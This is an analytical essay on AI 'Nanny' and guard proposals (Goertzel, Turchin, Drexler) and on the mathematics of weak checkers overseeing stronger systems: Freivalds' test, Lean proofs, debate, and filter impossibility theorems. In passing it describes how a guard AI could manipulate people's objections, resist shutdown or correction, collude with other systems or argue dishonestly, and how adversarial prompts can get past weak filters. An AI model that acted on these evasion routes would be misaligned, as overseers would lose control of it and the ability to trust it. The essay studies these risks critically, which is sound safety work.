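The AI researcher Ben Goertzel introduced the name "AI Nanny" in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He expected a *Singularity*, a period of technological change so fast that its outcome is radically uncertain, and thought nobody knew how to make it go well. The Nanny would delay the Singularity while people worked on the problem. Like a human nanny, it would look after humanity until humanity matured, and then leave.

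The Nanny would be an artificial general intelligence somewhat smarter than people. Goertzel suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which is a bigger gap than "somewhat" implies. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, both online and physical. It would also control a huge number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in buildings. It would choose the actions that it calculated would best achieve these preprogrammed goals:

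- a strong inhibition against changing its goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- handing over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods
- preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand
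- keeping an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals

The Nanny is less limited than it first appears. Its design inhibits rapid changes to its intelligence but does not prohibit them, and the inhibition does not cover slower changes. Goertzel mostly withholds self-modification and goal extension, but he leaves the Nanny free to learn and gives it more power to act than any government has.

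Goertzel argued that people cannot realistically halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that human agencies will be less and less able to monitor them. He also thought a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. His case also depends on a Nanny being significantly easier to build than an AI that could bring about a good Singularity.

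### What a bar on self-modification removes

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, objected that building a Nanny safely would require most of what a safe superintelligence requires. *Narrow AI Nanny* (Turchin, about 2018) cites them for the point that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the same control problems. The institute's position was already familiar when Goertzel's essay appeared. *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a LessWrong post about the essay, describes that position as the belief that anyone who can build a Nanny can probably build a friendly superintelligence too.

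Goertzel found this implausible. An AI that radically rewrites itself has to keep its goals through every rewrite, which raises difficult philosophical and technical problems. He also thought nobody could remove the uncertainty involved in creating something massively more intelligent than its creators. Building a Nanny, by contrast, was "merely" a very large and difficult project in science and engineering.

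He is right that barring self-modification removes the need to prove that goals will survive a rewrite, as it does for Yudkowsky's known-algorithm agent. In the comments on Althaus's post, jimrandomh agreed that capping an AI's intelligence below superintelligence is probably a good safeguard, but thought it made sense only for a short time, as a step in development and testing. He argued that if the AI has full control of the world, most of the difficulties of a friendly superintelligence remain.

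One problem is stating the Nanny AI's goals. The Nanny should avoid actions that most people would oppose, but jimrandomh pointed out that people's objections depend more on how an action is presented than on the action itself, and the Nanny could influence the presentation. It might split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or choose a plan too complicated for anyone to understand. People might also come to trust the Nanny so much that they stopped objecting to anything.

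The meaning of a goal can also change while its wording stays the same. For example, Goertzel hoped that people would eventually make copies of themselves, and that some copies would merge with powerful AI minds. The Nanny would then have to decide whether deleting a copy counts as an involuntary death, and whether ten copies of one person count as one human or ten when it works out what the majority would oppose. A bar on self-modification does not settle either question, because the Nanny would still have to extend its definitions to cases its designers had never considered.

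The builders also need a way to put the goals into the system. Goertzel assumed an architecture with explicitly written goals, and conceded that the job might be harder in an AI modelled closely on the human brain, whose workings its designers did not understand well. Neural networks present a similar difficulty. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) gives the example of a network trained to recognise cats, whose goal is not located in any single part of it. Current language models are also neural networks, so their developers cannot simply write an inhibition into them and expect it to hold.

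Some of the goals Goertzel proposed for the Nanny would also make it hard to remove. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applies mainly to AIs competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have no equals. But he also wanted the Nanny to prevent anything that threatened its ability to do its job, and to remain more powerful than any human for 200 years. An AI with those goals would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it never developed a drive for power on its own.

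People would also struggle to supervise the Nanny. When critics asked how it would recognise a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison may fairly describe how easily the Nanny could watch people, but it also puts people in the position of the chimps when they try to judge whether the Nanny has misunderstood its goals.

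The objection is therefore strong against Goertzel's version, although it does not prove that a Nanny would be as hard to build as a friendly superintelligence. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought a Nanny would be even harder, since the same arguments apply and the builders must also get the AI to grant a specific wish. He added that the idea is vague enough for many ordinary AGI projects to adopt the label without changing their work.

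### A guard made from narrow AI

Turchin tries to avoid these problems by leaving out general intelligence. He assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so he aims to prevent one from existing. The guard would be a collection of *narrow AI* systems, each built for a limited kind of problem, and its power would come from large amounts of data and the resources of a state. A face-recognition system, for example, can find one person among millions without any ability to plan.

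Turchin sets out a plan with four steps. First, a state uses narrow AI to gain a decisive lead over all others. It then uses that lead to take over the world. Next, it sets up a global surveillance system, which he calls *AI Police*. Finally, it bans advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path. Turchin presents the plan as the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, but says he does not recommend it and considers it dangerous and possibly immoral.

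The AI Police would identify every research centre capable of building advanced AI, install monitoring there, and look for early signs of illegal research elsewhere. Turchin points to the data company Palantir, whose software New Orleans used to identify potential criminals from their social network activity. The AI Police would do the same work as today's intelligence agencies without their blind spots, although Turchin worries that a centralised system could have a blind spot at its centre.

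Leaving out general intelligence makes the software easier to control, but people then have to supply the judgement. A narrow system can flag an unusual purchase of computer chips, but somebody has to decide whether the buyer plans to build a dangerous AI or a weather model. The officials who use the system then have to be controlled instead, and Turchin expects that they might be corrupt, or might have seized power for nationalistic reasons unrelated to AI safety.

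The plan also depends on having a lead over rivals. Turchin thinks that the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower is most likely to gain one, because it has money, secret data and experienced researchers, and can read other people's published work without sharing its own. The state would also have to know that it was ahead. The United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s, but in 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that it had the secret of the bomb too, which left the Americans unsure of their lead. Turchin proposes that the state first dominate in surveillance, so that it can see what all its rivals have. He compares this to the British codebreaking machines of the Second World War, whose operators could infer from German messages that the Germans had nothing similar.

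Even then, Turchin expects a lead to last no more than a year. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) define a decisive advantage more strictly, as a country's ability to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that even much more powerful AI would make this possible, since the country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. By their definition, a one-year lead is decisive only if the state can turn it into permanent control before the lead ends.

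Trying could be dangerous even if success is impossible. Patell and Guest argue that if rivals believe the United States is about to gain the power to destroy them as states, they may attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Promises of good behaviour would not fully reassure them, because governments change and a country's intentions may change once it has overwhelming power. Turchin's plan would give rivals even more reason to worry, because it includes a takeover. He acknowledges that a state that misjudged its lead could start a world war.

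Turchin also assumed that narrow AI would keep advancing while general AI lagged behind, which would give a state time to act. General-purpose language models have since made that assumption much less plausible.

### A level of ability that is safe to use

In the 2021 paper, Turchin suggests that there may be a level of ability at which an AI can do valuable work but cannot defeat the measures that confine it. He compares this to a nuclear power plant, whose operators keep the chain reaction going at a steady rate and prevent it from growing explosively. People could contain such an AI as long as it could not improve itself past that level.

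Turchin guesses that the safe level for an AI is about that of ten people working together, because one boss in a small organisation typically manages about that many. He thinks an AI above the level of a thousand people could break most of the defences he lists. He calls the figure of ten an intuitive bet, and no experiments support it. The threshold is probably not a single number, since he says the danger depends on a combination of particular skills, knowledge of the world and general problem-solving. An AI with mediocre reasoning might still be dangerous if it had excellent programming skills and access to money.

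The danger also depends on how often people use the AI. If each use has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, then

P(no catastrophe in n uses) = (1 − p)ⁿ

In Turchin's example, people consult an AI 1,000 times, and each use carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 90%, but it falls to 37% with 10,000 uses. Limiting the number of uses works reasonably well for an AI that answers a few important questions, but a global guard would have to run all the time. If it made one important decision an hour for 200 years, it would make about 1.75 million decisions, and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe would require a risk of about 1 in 17 million per decision.

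Containing one AI also does not constrain the others. Turchin points out that careful developers who confine their systems give an advantage to less careful ones. He proposes treating the whole outside world as the box, with an AI Nanny that monitors computer networks for unusual activity and can switch off segments of the internet. The threshold would then apply to everybody, but only if the Nanny could find every AI above it, including any built in secret.

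### Many services instead of one guard

Drexler's services model suggests a decentralised alternative. Drexler expects that people will have a wide range of superintelligent services before anyone builds a superintelligent agent with goals of its own. They could use some of these services to prepare defences before such an agent exists to oppose them. A dangerous agent that appeared later would face strong security already in place. It would not have the enormous technological lead that it has in many stories of an AI takeover.

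One service might search software for weaknesses, another might repair them, and a third might look for attacks. Drexler also proposes having AI systems check others of similar ability, to avoid a large capability gap between them. For example, one system could propose a plan, several others could look for flaws in it, and people could read the criticisms before deciding.

The systems might cooperate against people, but Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile and that designers can easily disrupt it. Developers can produce many different systems from the same technology by training them on different data and for different purposes, and then set them up as competitors or critics. A system could hide a flaw only if every critic stayed silent, including those that gain from exposing it.

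Differences between the systems also matter when none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose each of five critics misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it in about 1 case in 3,000. If the critics are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they could all miss it in 20% of cases, even though they never communicate. Systems trained on much of the same text by similar methods are probably somewhere in between, so preventing collusion is not enough to make five critics much better than one.

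The defences would also have to work before an attacker got the same services. Drexler accepts that malicious people could misuse services, and that his brief analysis of defence raises more questions than it can explore. In some fields, attack may be easier than defence. Designing a virus, for example, might take much less time than vaccinating the world against it, whereas finding a weakness in a program can take about as long as repairing it.

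Strong defences can alarm other countries, because most weapons useful for defence are also useful for attack. In 1987 Drexler proposed *active shields*, weapons with built-in limits that would let them respond to aggression but not start it. Patell and Guest discuss these as a way for a powerful country to reassure its rivals. A shield would not need to be perfect, since an attack that would probably fail is much less of a threat. But engineers would have to turn "aggression" into signals that a weapon can detect, and it isn't clear how to do this.

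A decentralised system might also stop being decentralised. Drexler thinks that if AI speeds up AI research, and one group keeps its best tools to itself, that group could get far ahead of the rest. Its rivals would then have to check a stronger system with weaker ones. Dividing complementary abilities between organisations, so that they depend on one another, might prevent this, but somebody would have to arrange it before one group pulled ahead.

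### A guard that nobody can correct

A guard that cannot change its goals keeps any mistakes its designers made. Goertzel answered only "Oops" when a critic asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny started, when it was too late to undo it.

The Nanny's openness to suggestions might help, but Goertzel conceded that it could misinterpret this goal as well. Jimrandomh called it a security hole, because it is hard to build an AI that accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones. A clever group could talk an easily persuaded Nanny into serving them, but a Nanny that is hard to persuade will also reject people who have found a real mistake. People can correct an ordinary frozen checker with a versioned update because they control the computer it runs on, but nobody could force an update on an AI that controlled the world's robots and had orders to remove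 threats to its work.

The 200-year limit does not solve this, since a serious mistake could do terrible harm in far less time. The limit may not hold either. Goertzel suggested restarting the Nanny for another couple of centuries if nobody had solved the hard problems after 200 years. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) considers both a Nanny that delays the Singularity and one that prevents it forever. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Althaus's post, compared the plan to the British income tax, which the government introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and Parliament has renewed every year since.

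The handover to a more intelligent AI is also a problem, because such an AI is one of the threatening technologies the Nanny has to prevent. Somebody would have to research it and build prototypes before it could take over. The Nanny might allow supervised research, as another commenter suggested, but it would then have to judge whether an AI smarter than itself was safe, which is the problem Goertzel wanted 200 years to solve.

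The guard would have to deal with each new generation of AI. A rule that limits large computer clusters, for instance, would stop working if somebody discovered how to build a dangerous AI on a small one. If, as Goertzel himself argues, dangerous projects will need fewer people and less money over time, the guard would have to watch more of the population ever more closely.

According to Turchin, a world government that does not adopt more advanced AI may fail to foresee new dangers, but adopting it will create new problems of control. Each upgrade would also have to preserve the original guarantees. Suppose a new version replaces the guard every 20 years, and each replacement has a 95% chance of preserving them. After ten replacements, the chance that they are still intact is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. AI has been changing much faster than that, so a real guard would probably need many more upgrades.

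### The price of watching everyone

Any of the centralised plans would require worldwide surveillance. Goertzel accepted that this would need something like a world government. Either one group would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than now. He thought cooperation would become easier once leaders understood the risks. Turchin would prefer a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, and thought a dangerous pandemic might persuade countries to form one. The Covid-19 pandemic, which began about two years later, did not persuade them to do so. Turchin says even a committee would need AI Police to monitor research.

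The Nanny's developers could also abuse it, for example by adding a secret password that made it obey them. Goertzel thought that an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely. He also argued that developers would be afraid to add a password, because anyone who suspected them might kidnap and torture them to get it. But honest developers would face the same danger, since they could not easily prove that there was no password.

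Turchin expects that a world government with such a system could become totalitarian, corrupt or both. People who fought it might turn to catastrophic terrorism, one of the things the system is supposed to prevent.

Goertzel agreed that the idea was odious and said part of him rebelled against it. He argued that government is odious too, but that large populations with dangerous technology need it. Just as people in the Stone Age could manage without a government, he argued, people have so far managed without a Nanny. He also thought cheap surveillance was coming whether or not anybody built a Nanny, and he challenged critics to name a realistic alternative that was less odious.

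This is a reasonable challenge if the alternative is a high risk of extinction and the Nanny would work. But the comparison with government overlooks that people can vote a government out, overthrow it or move to another country, which limits the damage a bad government can do. They could do none of these things under a Nanny that was smarter than they were and controlled the whole world.

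## What mathematics says a weaker checker can and cannot establish

A limited AI that guards against stronger ones has to judge work it could not have done itself, so it depends on tasks that are easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone who can count to nine can check the solution in a minute. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out the limits of this advantage for several kinds of problem.

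### Checking a product without multiplying

A matrix is a table of numbers, and running a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices. Suppose a powerful but untrusted computer reports that C is the product of A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The schoolbook method calculates each entry of C from one row of A and one column of B. For matrices with n rows and n columns, as *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains, this takes n multiplications for each of n² entries. Redoing the work this way therefore takes 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or 1 billion, multiplications.

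In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test. The checker flips a coin 1,000 times to produce a list r of zeros and ones. It then calculates Br, A(Br) and Cr, and accepts C if

A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes 1 million multiplications, so one round takes about 3 million. A correct C always passes, while a wrong one passes one round with probability at most 1/2 and k rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, according to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017). Twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, and a wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all.

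If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Suppose the checker has flipped every coin except the j-th. Changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes the i-th number in (AB − C)r by the nonzero entry, so the number cannot be zero both times. At least one of the coin's two results therefore exposes the error, which gives the bound of 1/2.

This holds for every wrong C, so it doesn't matter how capable the other computer is, as long as it cannot predict the coins. If it could predict that r began with two ones, it could add 5 to the first entry in a row of C and subtract 5 from the second, and the two changes would cancel. A frozen checker can run this test, but it needs new random numbers each time and has to keep them secret until it receives C.

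A check without randomness can miss the same errors every time. Ji and colleagues describe an older scheme that compares row and column totals. In their example, the correct product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and a memory fault swaps its columns to give (6, 5) and (6, 7). The row totals are still 11 and 13, and both column totals are still 12, so the scheme misses the fault.

It is unclear whether a fast test could do without randomness. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) reported that a deterministic test of about the same speed "remains elusive". In *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, Chen (2026) claims to prove that, for exact arithmetic on real numbers, a test that uses no randomness and never errs would take essentially as long as multiplication. This is only a claim for now, because generative AI developed the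 core of the proof and Chen invites others to verify it.

The work saved by checking also depends on the shape of the problem. *Maverick* (2026) applies Freivalds' test to language models that run on somebody else's computer. When the model multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers, the test takes about as much work as the multiplication. Even when the test takes much less work, it can confirm only that the outside computer did the arithmetic correctly. An answer containing a recipe for poison would pass if the arithmetic behind it was correct.

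### A kernel for proofs

Proof checkers apply the same principle to reasoning. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. Lean's *kernel*, a fixed program small enough for experts to examine closely, does the checking. A mathematician or an AI can find a proof by any method, including guesswork or a huge program that nobody understands, because the kernel checks the finished proof from the beginning. The kernel does not learn from use and has no aims. It is also useless at finding proofs, but it only has to check them.

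OpenAI gave this approach a large test on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Human referees cannot check proofs at anything near that rate. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

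The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign, so readers of a Lean proof do not have to look for sign errors. They still depend on experts to check the other results, and OpenAI warned that some of those could contain problems.

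Lean proofs can have gaps. An author can write "sorry" in place of an unproved step, and Lean will provisionally accept the step. Reviewers therefore search for that word and list every axiom a proof relies on. Quartz reported that the ten Lean proofs OpenAI released in August 2026, for problems open for at least ten years, contained no such placeholders.

A complete proof shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Somebody who forgets this can write a formula that looks right but means something else. A worse mistake is to state a theorem about objects with properties that no object can have together. Lean's kernel will then accept a proof of any claim about those objects, because no such objects exist.

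Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* makes this point about the August results, for which people helped to prepare the Lean versions. The comparison is usually much less work than reading the proof, because a 200-page proof may have a three-line statement, although the definitions behind those lines can be long. The comparison matters more if one AI writes both the statement and the proof, since it could then prove something easier than what people asked for. The kernel also does not determine whether a result is new or important. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the proofs.

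Developers can also use a kernel to check software. They could require an AI that writes a sorting program to supply a proof that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this requirement, so the developers must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for a program that runs a hospital.

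### A judge with stronger helpers

Many questions have no short proof that a judge can check alone. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, shows that a judge can decide more questions with help from stronger parties, even if it does not trust them.

The theory treats a computation as feasible if it takes *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a judge can solve alone in polynomial time. NP contains those for which the judge can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. For example, finding the factors of a huge number may be very hard, but a judge can easily check two proposed factors by multiplying them. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of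 memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

In an *interactive proof*, the judge questions one powerful prover. The judge chooses the questions at random, much as in Freivalds' test, so a lying prover cannot prepare for them. By 1990 theorists had proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE this way.

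In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who wins. They proved that if the debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. The same judge can decide only problems in NP when simply checking a single adviser's answer.

One example is a debate about how many prime numbers are below 16. There are six, but a debater called Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Her opponent, Bob, challenges the upper half, which contains only two. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second range. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and he challenges 14–15. Alice now has to claim that either 14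 or 15 is prime. The judge only needs to check that her numbers add up and that the number she picks is not prime, since 14 is 2 × 7 and 15 is 3 × 5.

Each round halves the range, so counting the primes below 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) would take 64 rounds. If Alice gives a wrong count for a range, her count for at least one of its halves must also be wrong. If she tells the truth, Bob has no wrong half to point to.

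But Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their results only analogies, and say that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the setting. Later researchers have tested this with people and language models.

### What later debate theory adds

A person's time is scarce even if the debaters' time is not. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge must read. They describe a computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, then the output and two inputs of that gate, so the total for a circuit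 with s gates is at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

For a circuit with about a billion (2³⁰) gates, the judge reads only 33 bits, even though Alice's transcript may be as long as the computation. This result also assumes all-powerful debaters, and reading so little does not help if Bob cannot find the faulty gate.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out in full an argument that people could check. For a large change to a program, this would mean documenting why every piece works.

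If debaters may leave parts of an argument unwritten until somebody challenges them, a dishonest debater can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test showing that x is not prime, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false. But to find out which, he would have to make progress on factoring x, and a widely used form of encryption is secure only if this is infeasible. He can only pick a range at random, and will usually pick one where Alice is right.

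*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob express uncertainty by giving a probability for each of Alice's claims. Alice must then choose a claim where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on the size of his error. In the factoring example, Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. If Alice cannot locate the factor either, she will probably choose a claim that is true, and Bob's estimate will be only 10 percentage points off. If she divides that range into ten again, his error falls to about 1 point. Alice therefore gets almost no reward for an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

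The paper proves that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to a dishonest Alice's can limit her average reward, but the bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims she makes at each level. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only if each step divides the problem into a few parts.

An honest Alice can rely on winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few bad studies will not change which side has the majority. But suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong up to 100% of the time. To avoid accepting false arguments, the protocol will reject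 such an argument even if it is correct, unless Alice can find a more stable version. A kernel is better for checking long chains of exact steps, which are common in mathematics and programming.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the corrected version, which appeared in July 2026. Errors like this are a good reason to check proofs by machine, particularly proofs about AI safety.

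All these results assume that the judge can reliably settle the last small question in a dispute. A judge can do this when the question is about a prime number or a logic gate. When the question is whether a sentence in a letter is manipulative, the theory simply defines the human judge's verdict as correct.

### Why no program can predict all harm

No checker, however powerful, can answer every question about what programs do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. *Rice's theorem* extends this result to any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no program can determine for every program whether it would ever print a given password.

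Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint of an article published in 2021, apply the same reasoning to AI. Suppose that somebody had a program Harm(R, D), which always determines correctly whether running program R on data D will harm people. Take any program T with input I, and build a new program that

1. runs T on I in isolation
2. then does something that harms people

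The new program causes harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the second step. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem by examining the new program. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist. The paper concludes that containing a superintelligence is incomputable, because a superintelligence could run any program.

The argument applies equally to a superintelligent checker examining programs written by schoolchildren, so it gives no special reason to distrust weak checkers.

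The theorem also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a strategy that stops a program when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise", with no missed harms and no false alarms for any possible program. The theorem does not cover a checker that may refuse whatever it cannot verify. When such a checker examines the program above, it finds a harmful second step, cannot prove that the program will never reach it, and refuses. It never lets a harmful program through, but it will sometimes refuse a harmless one, such as this program if T runs forever.

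Refusing every program would be useless, but a checker could accept only those that come with a safety proof that a kernel can check. It could stop every program after a million steps, so that it need not determine whether any would run forever. It could also examine each action as it comes up, as the water tank's shield does, instead of predicting everything the learner might do. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, although the paper's wording suggests that it does. A checker can count a program's lines or search it for a command that sends email.

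Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would need unrestricted programs and data about the whole world. If they are right, a checker that refuses what it cannot verify would refuse most of what people want from the AI. The theorem does not establish this, because it gives no estimate of how much useful work a cautious checker would allow.

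Their own illustration of how hard prediction is suggests some room for optimism, because people can often settle particular cases of a problem that no program solves in general. A *busy beaver* is a program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, among all programs of a given size in a very simple language. No general method can find busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the best known program with five states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers could not rule out that some 40 others of that size did better. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the five-state record stands, with a proof checked in Coq, another proof assistant.

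### Ashby's law and the off switch

Another objection is that a simple checker has too few responses for a complicated opponent. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control systems, formulated this in the 1950s as the *law of requisite variety*. A regulator tries to keep some outcome steady despite disturbances. If, under any given response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes, then

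number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

When each number is measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm, the division becomes a subtraction.

A dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. An opponent turns it from 0 to any position, so there are eight possible disturbances, or 3 bits. The regulator wants the dial back at 0 but can only leave it alone or turn it back four places, which is two responses, or 1 bit. It can move the dial from 4 to 0, 5 to 1, 6 to 2 and 7 to 3. Four final positions remain possible, or 2 bits, and no way of using the two responses will reduce that number. To return the dial to 0 every time, the regulator needs eight responses.

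A checker can sometimes constrain an AI system with fewer responses than the system has ways of causing trouble, because the law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. A reset button that returns the dial to 0 from any position breaks this assumption. All eight disturbances then lead to the same outcome, so the regulator needs only one button. Switching a machine off can work in the same way. If one switch stops a thousand harmful plans, the checker does not need a separate countermeasure for each.

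The checker still has to recognise when to use the off switch, unless it uses it every time. It only needs to separate harmful plans from harmless ones, which takes less information than identifying the exact plan, but this may be the hard part when a plan is subtle. Switching the system off must also lead to the same safe outcome whatever was happening before. Stopping a text generator nearly always does, but cutting a car's engine has different results in a car park, on a motorway and on a level crossing, so the checker again needs different responses for different situations.

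### Filters with less computing power than the model

Many companies place a *filter* in front of a language model to block prompts (user requests) that would lead to harmful answers. The filter must use little compute, or it would make the service much slower and more expensive, so it is a weak checker guarding a stronger model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such filters can fail completely.

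The theorem states that, for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts, about as fast as the innocent source, that can make the model produce harmful outputs. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

The result assumes that the filter, when in use, does not have full access to the model's parameters and architecture, though its designers may experiment with the model during training. It also assumes that the filter lets innocent prompts through with high probability, and that *time-lock puzzles* exist. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it without a long computation. Cryptographers have proposed puzzles of this kind, and many believe they are secure, but nobody has proved it.

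If this filter refused whatever it could not verify, it would have to refuse innocent prompts too, because it cannot distinguish them from adversarial ones. That would defeat the purpose of a public chatbot. A system that accepts only a few fixed commands could still use a filter, because its innocent prompts would not be varied enough for the theorem to apply.

The theorem shows that some model defeats all fast filters, but not that every model does. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that attacks on computer security have often looked contrived until somebody used one. In 2016, for example, thieves exploited a flaw that had seemed only theoretical in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, and stole more than $60 million. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it does not estimate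 how often filters fail on ordinary models.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that read a model's answers. For every language model, there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful and no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, neither the model nor the filter can consult this standard of harm. The theorem is about answers whose harm is not apparent from reading them, such as a harmful business plan that looks ordinary. If harm is easy to recognise from the answer, as with a list of stolen passwords, building a filter is easy.

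They use these results to criticise *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes a guardrail as capable as the AI it guards. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted AI if such a guardrail exists. One possible answer is that the guardrail only predicts, while the other AI can carry out tasks. That would be a reason to keep both, but the guardrail would no longer be a weak checker or one that needs little compute.

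The theorem does not rule out other arrangements either. A filter could use as much computing power as the model or read the model's internal calculations. Developers could limit what the model can do after it receives a bad prompt, as the shield limits the learner at the water tank.

### Which actions have cheap checks

Few of the actions people want from an AI are matrix products, but many have some property that a simple program can check.

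| What the checker has to establish | Cheap check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix product is correct | Freivalds' test with secret coins | Whether the calculation serves a harmful purpose |
| A program meets a formal specification | A kernel, if somebody supplies a proof | Whether the specification includes everything that matters |
| A task stays within a budget of time or money | A counter that cuts it off | What the task does with the budget |
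| An action is on a permitted list | Looking it up | Whether permitted actions do harm in combination |
| A message will not mislead its reader | None known | |
| A long program has no harmful behaviour, when nobody has specified harm | None known | |
| A plan will hurt nobody over the next year | None known | |

In the rows where checking is easy, somebody has stated an exact condition, and the checker has all the evidence it needs when it decides. A payment of $90 is under a limit of $100, no matter who ordered it. Whether the payment is a bribe depends on an understanding between two people that does not appear in the transaction. Most of the evidence needed to judge a year-long plan does not exist yet when the checker decides.

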